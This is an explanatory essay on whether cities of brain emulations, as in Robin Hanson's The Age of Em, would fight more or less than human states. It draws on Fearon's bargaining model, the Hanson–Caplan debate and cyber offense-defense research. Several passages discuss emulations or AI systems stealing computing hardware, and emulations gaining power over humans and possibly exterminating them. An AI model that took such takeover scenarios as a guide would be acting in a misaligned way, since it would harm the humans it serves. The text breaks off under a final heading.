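# Would a world of emulated minds have more or less war?

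## Emulated minds, their cities and the theory of why wars happen

A brain emulation is software that copies the signal processing of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. If emulations became possible and cheap, most of the world's workers might eventually be emulations living in competing cities of computer hardware. There is a small literature on whether such cities would fight more or less than human states do. The answer depends on how emulations would live and why wars happen.

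The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of a world of emulated minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", his term for an emulation, has the memories, skills and mental habits of the scanned person. Hanson assumes that scientists will still understand brains poorly when the first emulations run, so engineers will be able to copy a mind and make a limited set of tweaks to it but not redesign it. This assumption matters because it keeps emulations psychologically human. Without it, there would be little reason to use human history and economics to guess at their behaviour.

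Emulations would differ from people mainly because they are software. Anyone with blank hardware and the right file could make a copy. The copy would start with the same memories as the original and diverge from then on. All the emulations copied from one original human would form a *clan*. An employer could train one worker and then copy that worker a million times.

An emulation can also save its state. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of *subjective time*, the time an emulation experiences. If a fire destroys the hardware but an archive survives elsewhere, a new copy can start from that archive, missing only the experience since it was saved.

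An emulated mind can experience more or less time than passes on the calendar, because the same mind can run on faster or slower hardware. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical emulation in his scenario is a *kilo-em*, which runs at 1,000 times human speed and experiences about 2.7 years in one calendar day.

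Owners and employers can delete emulations, and emulations can choose to end. In Hanson's scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work, starting at the beginning of a workday and ending or retiring by its close. He expects emulations to think of this less as death than as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. Several arguments about war depend on this prediction of how human minds would adapt to a situation no human has been in.

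### Hanson's scenario

Emulations in this world meet and work in virtual reality, so they care more about signal delay than about roads. Kilo-ems can meet comfortably if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres. Light covers the 30-kilometre round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. Physical travel seems extremely slow to emulations. Most therefore crowd into a few very dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes take up roughly half the volume. These cities govern themselves and are the main political units.

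Wages would fall close to subsistence, because as long as a worker earns more than the hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy of that worker, and the extra copies push the wage down. Hanson thinks that once about 1,000 humans have competing emulations in the labour market, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Emulations would be poor in this sense, but they would not suffer hunger, sickness or physical exhaustion. Most of the wages would go to the 1,000 or so most productive clans, whose members would know one another very well.

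The economy doubles every few weeks, because factories can turn out workers as quickly as machines. Hanson bases this figure partly on how long present-day factories take to duplicate their own mass and partly on the historical trend in growth rates. His estimate that the era lasts a calendar year or two is less well supported, because he extrapolates it from only three earlier eras, foraging, farming and industry. For a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, that is between 1,000 and 2,000 subjective years. Ordinary humans live comfortably at the margins throughout the era.

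Hanson assumes cheap emulations and then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields. For each unknown, he chooses either the most likely value or a simple one. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He sets aside strong worldwide limits on copying, which would keep wages up and change his predictions, because they would need surveillance that is hard to manage. He expects fewer small wars but more big ones.

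### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The report's minimum standard for an emulation includes a complete and accurate wiring map, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and the chemical systems that adjust how neurons respond.

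No model of any animal meets that standard. The most complete whole-animal simulations are of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons. They reproduce basic behaviours by linking a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. Even in this worm, researchers have recorded only about half of the neurons at once.

Claims about emulating the fruit fly have gone beyond what has been achieved. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of roughly 140,000 fly neurons connected to a simulated body, which walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The company acknowledged that its staff chose the mapping from neurons to movements by hand and that learning was largely missing. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the body model already contained the routines for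 walking and grooming, so even random signals from the "brain" could have produced fly-like behaviour. This criticism of the demonstration seems right, and Eon Systems itself calls the work a first step.

Better data arrived in September 2026, when Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announced a full wiring map of the male fly, along with a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from the same larval zebrafish, a pairing that had been exceptionally rare. But the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons and omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. He wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" in response to the many online demonstrations that followed the map's release.

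Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the size of a human brain, on 11.2 million processor cores. They derived the model from magnetic resonance imaging, which is far too coarse to show individual synapses, and the program regenerates connections by a fixed procedure as it runs, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's brain. The largest volume of human brain tissue mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

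Forecasts put the first human emulation decades away. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that it will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that emulation first succeeds in much smaller brains, and he allows for an error of another 20 to 50 years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives a twenty-year horizon for a functional digital twin of the human brain. Anders Sandberg's older model, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), gave a significant chance of arrival before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all. Even a first emulation would be far from Hanson's scenario, which needs copies cheap enough to replace most human workers.

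Hanson assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be "less than halfway" to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving a substantial period of high demand for emulated labour. But AI systems not based on brain scans already do a good deal of skilled work, while emulation has not progressed beyond worms and partial flies. The question about war is therefore conditional. If emulations came to make up most of the population, under conditions something like Hanson's, would they fight more or less than humans do?

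### Why wars happen

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides fight instead of reaching an agreement. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power the war ends in.

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, and let x be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A also loses an amount a by fighting and B loses an amount b, in the same units as the stake. A can expect p − a from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more. B can expect 1 − p − b, and since its share of a settlement is 1 − x, it prefers any settlement in which x is below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any split with x between p − a and p + b to fighting. This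 interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width is a + b.

If A wins with probability p = 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. These add up to 0.8 because the war destroys the other 0.2. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

The assumptions behind this are fairly weak. There has to be some true probability of victory, the stake has to be divisible, and neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Since the model doesn't refer to bodies or nations, it can cover parties very unlike human states. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses it to study conflict between humans and AI systems, and it applies at least as easily to cities of emulated humans.

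In this model, reducing the losses from fighting is not enough to cause war. If backups cut each side's losses to 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61, but both sides still do better with a settlement in that range than with war. Most of their margin for error is gone, though, and Fearon analyzes where the errors and failures come from.

One source is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces and willingness to fight than their rivals do. They could share what they know, but a state that looks stronger gets a better deal, so leaders exaggerate and rivals discount what they hear. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.75, while B puts A's chances at 0.5. With costs of 0.1 each, A will accept no less than 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so no deal is possible. In general, this happens when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate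 of them by more than their combined costs, a + b. With costs of 0.01 each, a gap of three percentage points would be enough to rule out a deal.

Bargaining can also fail when both sides have the same information. A *commitment problem* arises when one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal and no higher authority can enforce it. A state whose power is growing can demand better terms next year, whatever it signs today, and rapid growth could make this problem severe among emulations. A *first-strike advantage*, a gain from attacking before the other side does, makes promises not to attack hard to believe. Some territory is a source of military strength, so giving up part of it invites a demand for the rest.

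Fearon was less convinced by a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided. His example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. In principle, the parties could nearly always pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gives A the throne with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from the war in the example above. But the loser has to accept the result of the draw. Powell (2006) therefore concluded that a bargaining range still exists when stakes are indivisible, and that the real problem is committing to the agreement.

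Leaders may also start wars because they don't bear the costs themselves. Fearon thought this very important in practice but left it out of his analysis, which treats each state as a single actor. To add it to the same arithmetic, suppose that A's ruler personally gains 0.15 from a war, perhaps by silencing rivals at home, while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. The ruler will then accept no settlement below 0.75, but B, which still faces a cost of 0.1, will concede no more than 0.7, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Among emulations, the risk of such wars would depend heavily on who governs a city and whether the rulers' own hardware and archives are at risk.

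Political scientists often explain war by the *security dilemma*, in which what one side does to protect itself makes the other side less safe. For example, a city of emulations might copy 10,000 guards to protect its power supply, but those guards could also attack a neighbouring city. Fearon accepts that the dilemma can drive arms races and competition for territory. He denies that it explains war by itself, because frightened states still have a bargaining range, and something else has to stop them from reaching a deal within it. Emulated cities could therefore arm heavily against one another but seldom fight.

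### What would count as more war

"More war" can mean more wars, a larger share of the population killed, or more spending on arms, and these can move in opposite directions. For emulations, the frequency of war also depends on whether it is measured in calendar or subjective time. If kilo-ems fought one war per subjective century, a human historian would record ten wars per calendar year. That rate would be catastrophic in calendar terms, but the kilo-ems might see their age as fairly peaceful. The table converts some of the quantities in Hanson's scenario, treating his "few weeks" as three weeks.

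| Event | Calendar time | Subjective time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between wars, at one per subjective century | about 5 weeks | 100 years |
| A war that lasts one calendar week | 1 week | about 19 years |
| One doubling of the economy | 3 weeks | about 57 years |
| The whole era | 1 to 2 years | 1,000 to 2,000 years |

Whether to count wars in subjective or calendar time depends on who is affected. Subjective time better measures what an emulation would live through. Hanson expects minds to stay competitive for at most a few subjective centuries, so at one war per subjective century, a long career would include two or three. Calendar time matters more to the humans at the margins, who would have about five weeks between wars to repair any damage.

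The number of wars also depends on how many states there are. Two hundred states make 19,900 possible pairs of enemies, while ten city-states make 45, so the number of wars could fall steeply without anyone becoming more peaceful. But if the ten cities were of equal size, a war between any two would involve a fifth of the world's population.

Deaths are harder to count than wars. Most copies in Hanson's scenario stop running within a subjective day even in peacetime, so the number of deleted copies would be enormous every year and would be a poor measure of war. Counting only the emulations that lose their running copy and every archive would show almost no deaths in many attacks. Adding up the subjective experience that people lose would treat the destruction of a five-minute-old copy and of a two-hundred-year-old veteran very differently. Any of these totals might climb higher if enemies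 can't agree on limits. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by respecting obvious lines, such as sparing civilians or staying within a border. Goldstein argues that such limits are harder to agree on when the two sides have no matching civilians, cities or territory to spare. Emulated city-states would at least both have cities, but a line between soldiers and civilians means less where either can become the other by loading a different copy.

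Arms spending is the easiest of the three measures to compare with the human record, because the share of income spent on weapons and guards is the same in subjective and calendar time. It also reflects rivalry that never turns into fighting. If two cities each spent a third of their income on defence for a subjective millennium but never fought, they would have no wars or casualties on record, yet they would have spent as much as a very large war would cost.

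## Robin Hanson's forecast: fewer small wars, more large ones

In the summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson names four influences on war among emulations. They would be poor, which suggests more war, and old, which suggests less. They would live in big cities, which suggests fewer small wars but more big ones. They need not fear death, but they would fear the destruction that war brings. He does not combine the four into an overall estimate.

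Hanson reaches such claims by applying established research to one feature of the scenario at a time. His earlier chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) used the same approach, combining "basic social theory" with common sense and trend projection. In *Introduction*, which opens the book, he says he tries not to be creative or contrarian. He wants a simple "baseline" from which others can work out variations, and he calls its details "educated and often weak guesses". Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, reports that he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

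In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that he would look at the period after the transition, "once things have settled down a bit". That leaves out the months in which emulations first displace human workers and some cities pull far ahead of others. Those months may be the most dangerous, because sudden shifts in power are one of Fearon's main reasons why bargaining fails.

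### Poverty, age and the fear of destruction

The link between poverty and war fits Hanson's account of history. Hanson writes that farmers expanded war along with marriage, trade, law and religion, and that industrial wealth later allowed a partial return to forager values. He expects near-subsistence wages to push emulations back towards farmer culture. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), he argued that warfare had first increased and then decreased. War was hard for foragers because their enemies were far away, moved unpredictably and owned little worth taking. As people settled more densely, targets became easier to find and reach. Emulated cities would be denser than any that farmers built and full of valuable hardware, which is another reason to expect more war.

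But "poor" here means only that each worker earns little. Asked about falling wages after the 2012 talk, Hanson said the whole economy would grow rapidly because the population would rise much faster than wages fell. A city government could have enormous resources while its workers barely covered their hardware rent, and those workers wouldn't be hungry. If poverty leads to war because desperate people have little to lose, or because poor states can't keep order, the human link between poverty and war may not hold in such a city.

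The claim about age depends on subjective age. Most emulations would be near their peak productivity, at 50 or more subjective years. A new copy would remember all of those years, so constant copying would not make the population young. Hanson expects older emulations to "prefer peace to excitement", lie less, commit fewer crimes, and be more trusting and composed. These predictions are about temperament, and "peace" here is closer to a quiet life than to peace between states. A city of calm, trusting people can still go to war if its leaders stand to gain or expect an attack.

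Hanson thinks emulations would worry much less than humans do about losing their current copy. They would worry about "mind theft", in which someone steals a copy of their mental state and can then torture it or put it to work, and about the collapse of their civilization. Minds that had grown too inflexible to compete would retire to much slower speeds, where living is cheap. How long they lived would then depend mainly on whether their society stayed stable, since a collapse or a big revolution could kill them.

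Retirees would therefore have a strong interest in avoiding large wars, but they might not have much influence. Hanson thinks that giving every emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. Under that rule, a retiree running at a thousandth of a worker's speed would have a thousandth of the worker's vote. Unless retirees also held a lot of property, they would have almost no say in whether to risk a collapse, even though they would have the most to lose from it.

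### Why so few cities

Of the four claims, the one about big cities has the most detailed argument behind it. A human city stops growing when congestion and lack of space outweigh the benefits of being near other people. In *The Future Of Cities*, Hanson argues that emulations would loosen most of these limits because they would need less room, be easier to transport, and have fewer dealings with the countryside. They would also need new kinds of infrastructure, so the locations of existing cities would constrain them less.

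Signal delay keeps kilo-ems that want to meet within about 15 kilometres of one another, and faster minds have to be closer still. In the 2012 talk, Hanson put the limit at about 1,000 kilometres for emulations running at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times. In each case, speed multiplied by distance is roughly 15,000 kilometres.

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist, doubted that emulations would crowd into much larger cities. He argued that telecommuting has done little to change human cities, and that virtual beings should have even fewer social reasons to live near others. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that virtual meetings would be nearly perfect substitutes for meeting in person, at least at close distances, but that fast emulations could notice delays even across a city. He added that perhaps 20% of emulations would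 also do physical work, and that all of them would need hardware that somebody maintains. If emulations typically run about a thousand times faster than humans, Hanson's argument is stronger. Caplan's objection would be much stronger if most ran at human speed, since they could then meet comfortably across the whole planet.

Hanson describes how concentrated the population would be with a *size distribution*, which gives the number of cities of each size. His is a power law, in which the number of cities larger than size s is proportional to 1/s^α. When α is 1, small, medium and large cities each hold about the same share of the population. When α is below 1, most people live in a few giant cities. The table shows an invented world for each case, with four sizes of city.

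| Size of city | Number of cities if α = 1 | Total population | Number of cities if α = ½ | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1 | 16 million | 1 | 16 million |
| 4 million | 4 | 16 million | 2 | 8 million |
| 1 million | 16 | 16 million | 4 | 4 million |
| 250,000 | 64 | 16 million | 8 | 2 million |
| Share living in the largest city | | 25% | | 53% |

Hanson estimates that today's cities, firms and nations have an α of about 1, and he expects the sizes of emulated cities to be much more unequal. A historical pattern, which he calls "simple if mysterious", also supports this expectation. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50, farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people today live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million, so typical community size in each era has been roughly the square of the size in the era before. If the pattern continued, emulated communities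 would have about a trillion members, which could be the entire emulated population. This is weak evidence, since the pattern has only three cases and no known cause, but the argument from signal delay does not depend on it.

In *The Future Of Cities*, Hanson concluded that most emulations might live in half a dozen huge cities or fewer, possibly just one. He thinks national borders limit the size of the largest human cities, because countries are reluctant to let a foreign city absorb their urban activity. His evidence is that the biggest city holds 53% of the urban population in South Korea, 44% in Japan and 24% in Mexico. If emulated cities outgrew those limits, only about half a dozen nations would have much political power. Caplan objected that nations would not have time to merge, but they would not need to if nearly all of the growth happened in a few cities, because the nations containing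 those cities would end up with nearly all of the people.

### From a few cities to fewer, larger wars

Two towns can go to war over a dispute only if they have separate governments and armies. Once both are districts of one city, courts, police and local politics handle the dispute, so concentration should reduce the number of small wars. Whether it also produces more large ones depends on how many rivals each state has.

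Suppose 200 human states of equal size each have five rivals within reach. That makes 500 pairs of rivals, and a war between any pair involves 1% of the world's population. Now suppose six equal cities hold everyone, and each city has the other five as rivals. That makes 15 pairs, and a war between any pair involves a third of the population. If a pair is as likely to fight in one world as in the other, the six cities have about one thirty-third as many wars, but each war is about 33 times as large. The average person is therefore as likely to live in a state at war in the second world as in the first.

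On these assumptions, concentration leads to rarer but larger wars with the same total amount of fighting, which fits Hanson's forecast of fewer small wars and more large ones. Large wars may still do more harm than the same amount of fighting spread over many small ones, because they leave less of the world undamaged to help rebuild.

The most doubtful assumption is that each pair of nations is equally likely to fight. Hanson expected that with only half a dozen powerful nations, there would be "easier global coordination", which would make war between any two of them less likely. If most emulations lived in a single city, there would be almost no wars between major states. In that case, he imagines a "competitive world government", with other cities ready to replace the leading one if it governs badly. But if its residents started leaving, the leading city might prefer to fight while it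 was still the strongest.

### Four influences without a common scale

Hanson gives the direction of each influence but not its size. If poverty doubled the frequency of war and age halved it, the two would cancel out, but if poverty tripled it instead, there would be 50% more war. Both results are consistent with his claims.

The influences also act on different things. Poverty and age affect how willing people are to fight. City size affects how many wars are possible and how many people each one involves. Fear of destruction makes war less attractive, and so widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to it. Estimating the combined effect would require a model of how these influences interact, and human history offers little guidance because hardly any societies have had populations that were both very poor and very old.

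In *Big War Remains Possible* (July 2019), Hanson responded to a poll in which most of his Twitter followers expected deaths from war to stay below the median of the past four centuries until 2100. He wrote that predicting a big departure from the historical trend requires some basis in theory, and that the theoretical arguments he had heard for optimism "seem quite inadequate". By that standard, a forecast for emulations should start from the human rate of war and move away from it only as far as the four influences justify. That adjustment can't be estimated without knowing how large the influences are.

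### Would owners copy only docile people?

Caplan accepts the premise of cheap emulation for the sake of argument but rejects much of what Hanson concludes from it. He accuses Hanson of "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a situation it was never designed for, and puts the chance that the economy would double every month at one in a million, even if emulations exist. Hanson answered that the moves to farming and to industry also brought huge jumps in growth, despite obstacles that might have seemed decisive beforehand. Caplan's complaint applies more strongly to war, because economists at least have standard models of growth, while the links between war and income or age are patterns among human states, and nobody knows whether they would hold for people who can be copied.

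Caplan (2016) objects more specifically that the emulated population would not resemble ordinary people. He argues that most humans would not regard emulations as human, and neither would the law. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead them to choose docile people and treat the copies as slaves. Owners could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard. Because owners would breed emulations for docility, like farm animals, he sees "little reason to fear organized rebellion".

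Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are "not remotely 'robot-like'", and he asked Caplan to name workers who were. He added in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would value docility above all else only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case slaves would be a bad investment compared with free workers. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Caplan's best counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists did complex work quickly under the threat of death.

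Supervision is another difficulty for Caplan. Peter McCluskey, a reader who commented on Caplan's post, noted that an owner who checked on workers once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the workers' time. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, where slavery did not work well. Human owners could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but would have to trust them. Hanson's view of the workforce seems more plausible for skilled jobs, though his evidence comes from workers who are free to quit.

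Even if Caplan is right, docility would make rebellion less likely but not war between cities, because docile soldiers fight when their owners tell them to. Humans who lived far from the fighting and risked only their investments would decide whether to go to war, so the emulations' preferences would hardly matter, and neither would Hanson's points about poverty and age. The argument about city size would still hold, since it depends on where the hardware is and not on who commands it.

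If emulations did keep ordinary human personalities, Caplan thinks they would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations and would probably then do terrible things to biological humans. He calculates that even a 0.5% risk per generation comes to around 40% per human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. Kilo-ems experience 1,000 subjective years per human year, so each generation would last only ten subjective years. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 per human year, and the risk would be about 18%.

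The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation. If the danger depends mostly on whether laws and institutions are sound, a society that has survived fifty generations is probably safer than a new one, and the cumulative risk grows more slowly. The same reasoning applies to wars between cities. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that he had offered few guarantees and a "reasonable hope" that emulations would spare humans because both relied on the same legal and financial systems. After the two men debated in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30%. He has given no such estimate for wars between cities.

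### Conflicts inside the cities

In *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book for Reason, Ronald Bailey listed conflicts that could break up emulated society: between competing cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans. He added that short-lived copies might refuse to be deleted, which Hanson does not expect. Bailey argued that each copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity. But he recognized that such a revolt might fail, because a copy that receives only enough energy and computing time for its task has little chance to work out how to avoid deletion.

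Hanson gives a partial answer in his book, where he writes that most emulations would remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for. An emulation that had deleted hundreds of its own copies without regret might well accept being deleted itself. But a copy that has just fallen in love, or learned something its employer wants to hide, has a reason to keep living that the original didn't have when it agreed.

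Everything on Bailey's list except war between cities could happen within a single city, where the city-size argument does not apply. Hanson expects differences in speed to create classes, possibly living in separate districts, and he thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate city politics. He also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than among humans, because leaders could run faster than their subjects and give the most sensitive posts to copies of themselves. Such rulers might suppress unrest more easily, but if they failed and civil war broke out in one of six equal cities, it would involve a sixth of the world's population.

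## The case for more conflict: stolen computers, first strikes and expendable copies

Hanson forecasts larger wars mainly because he expects few cities. Other writers give reasons for emulations to fight that don't depend on the number of cities. An enemy could steal the hardware that emulations run on and use it at once, and some emulations might accept losses that no human population would.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg connect the danger to computer security. Their central condition is whether owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles, which are in effect computing time. If they can, emulation appears comparatively safe, but if computing time is ultimately easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. These are economic rights, meaning the practical ability to keep thieves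 out, which a law against theft doesn't provide unless it can be enforced.

### What a thief gains

An army that captures a factory still has to find people to run it, and local workers may refuse, work slowly or sabotage the machines. A city that seizes computers full of emulations could erase the residents and run copies of its own soldiers and workers almost immediately. Eckersley and Sandberg point out that malware could erase an emulation without damaging the hardware. That would make assassination easier than it is among humans, and the attacker could keep the computer.

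Suppose two rival cities each have 100 units of hardware. If one bombs 50 of the other's units, it ends up with twice as much hardware as its rival. If it steals them instead, it has three times as much, 150 units against 50, and can use the stolen hardware for the next theft. A kilo-em hacker experiences about six weeks of subjective time in an hour, so even a theft that the victim reverses the same day could be worthwhile.

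There is a rough parallel in human history. In the passage Econlib quoted, Hanson says war was hard for foragers partly because captured women could easily escape. He thinks wars to seize women became more tempting once people treated marriage as property. An emulation running on its captor's hardware could not walk away as a forager's captive could.

Mind theft would have military uses too. Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy could give someone great power. A stolen copy of a city's security chief, for example, would know everything the chief knew at the time of copying, and the thief could start again with a fresh copy whenever an interrogation failed.

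The thief could also put stolen minds to work, but Hanson does not think slavery would be very profitable. When wages are near subsistence, an owner who pays the market price for hardware keeps little of what a slave earns. Theft removes that cost, so nearly all of a worker's earnings become profit. But the thief could earn about as much by running its own trusted workers on the stolen hardware, so it would have little reason to keep residents running unless they had secrets or rare skills. Most residents therefore seem more likely to be erased than enslaved.

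### If the attacker always wins

One of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". Fearon's bargaining model helps explain why such a world would be so dangerous. Let f be the probability that A wins if it strikes first, and s the lower probability that A wins if B strikes first. As before, a and b are the two sides' losses from fighting. A will reject any settlement that gives it less than f − a, which it can expect from attacking. B could attack too, so it will concede no more than s + b. A peaceful settlement therefore exists only if f − s, the advantage of striking first, is no greater than the combined losses, a + b.

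With losses of 0.1 each, two cities could barely keep the peace if f were 0.6 and s were 0.4, by dividing the stake equally. If the attacker always wins, f is 1 and s is 0, and no settlement is possible unless the combined losses are at least as large as the whole stake. An attack that leaves the hardware intact keeps the losses small, so each city would have to strike first or expect to be attacked, even if both wanted only safety.

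The attackers might not be emulations. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, one member argued that a highly competent non-human AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation fairly easily. This is only a forum comment, but the problem is real, since capable AI has arrived well before emulation. The security of an emulated city might depend less on its emulated guards than on its AI systems and those of its rivals.

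### Attack and defence in computer security

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments that cyber attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how advances in AI would affect each one. He found that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. Scholars seem to lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage, but they do not agree. Even estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. On land, the old rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. If that rule also held for computing power, two equal cities would have little to fear from each other.

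Some of the defenders' advantages on Lohn's list would carry over to emulated cities. Defenders choose the layout of their own systems and can watch their own networks, while an attacker has to find a way through. They can also recover from an attack, and archives would help as long as the owner still controlled hardware to load them on. Other advantages would weaken. Defenders outnumber attackers today, but a hostile city could copy its best hacker a million times. Most attackers today also act outside the law, but no police force would have authority over rival city-states.

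Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when. Emulation would probably add to these advantages by making everyone more alike. If 1,000 clans do most of the work, a deception that fools one copy may fool a million others. Cities might also run their minds on similar software, so a city that sets 10,000 copies to search its own software for flaws would learn how to break into its neighbours' computers, and the neighbours would know it. Eckersley and Sandberg warn that emulations might distrust one another and mistake even well-meant defensive measures for preparations to attack.

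Cyberattacks have done fairly little lasting damage in human wars, and Lohn notes their limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But human victims live outside the computer, so an attack that erases a company's files costs it money. A cyberattack could kill an emulation by erasing it and all its archives.

Lohn also examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict, taken from Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. Two are that superiority is fleeting and that cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons. If both are true, conflict among emulations would be harder to avoid. A secret flaw gives access only until the victim finds and repairs it, so a city that has discovered one must use it before then.

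This leaves open whether owners could protect their computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg point to arguments that they could, and on that basis tentatively recommend developing emulation through open science and free software. They add that openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Some thefts would surely succeed in either case. For war between cities, the important question is whether one city could take a large share of another's hardware before the owner cut the power or the network connection. That is much harder than breaking in, and the present record of cybercrime and espionage is little evidence of whether a city could do it.

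### The race to the first emulations

The risk of war could rise before any emulated city exists. Hanson told io9 that if most governments were slow and cautious about emulations, the new economy would grow in the few places that welcomed them, and those places "would soon dominate the world". A government that believed this would have reason to race for the lead, or to stop whoever was ahead. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) adds that a country with a large enough lead could disarm the others.

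Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg's model of arrival dates, published the same year, suggests how much this could matter. In 56% of the runs that reached emulation, computing power was the last requirement to be met, and a million dollars could then run at most one emulation at human speed. In most of the others, scientists learned how to turn a scan into a running mind only after computers had become very cheap, so a million dollars could run many emulations from the start, and several billion in the more extreme runs. Sandberg calls the percentages highly dependent on the model and questions how much weight the most extreme cases deserve.

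Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, so by Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning, emulations are now less likely to arrive gradually. High costs still offer some protection, because a simulation that needs millions of processor cores, as *CerebroSim* did, cannot replace many workers.

They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably one person's copies would be less likely to take over if many people's emulations began together. But if scans accumulate while scientists are learning how to run them, the breakthrough could be very sudden. A government might discover that a rival had gained a huge workforce in a month, which is the kind of shift that makes bargaining fail.

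Some objections to hurrying come from outside the literature on war. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to produce partial emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give dangerous capabilities to builders of other AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, being first would bring little power, there would be much less reason to race, and Hanson's world of emulated workers would never come about.

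### Humans against emulations

Eckersley and Sandberg also consider that humans might react violently as emulations gained power, especially if human wages fell. In Hanson's scenario, wages would fall too low for a human to live on. People who owned shares or land might do well, but those who relied on wages would lose their income within months.

Humans would have the best chance of winning such a conflict at the beginning, when they still controlled nearly all the power stations and armies. If emulations started with 1% of humanity's economic strength and doubled it every three weeks while the human economy stood still, they would match it in about 20 weeks. The emulations could promise not to misuse their later strength, but nothing would force them to keep that promise. This is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem, and some humans would see the first few weeks as their last chance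 to act.

Fighting still seems unlikely to start as a war of all humans against all emulations. The first emulations would work for human firms, and many people would be getting rich from them. Human governments would protect them, so an attack on their hardware would be an attack on a country. War is therefore more likely between states that had adopted emulations and states that had not. Shulman describes how countries that restricted the new workforce might have to lift the restrictions to keep pace, or might have a less regulated country's values imposed on them, possibly by force.

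### A population that accepts its own destruction

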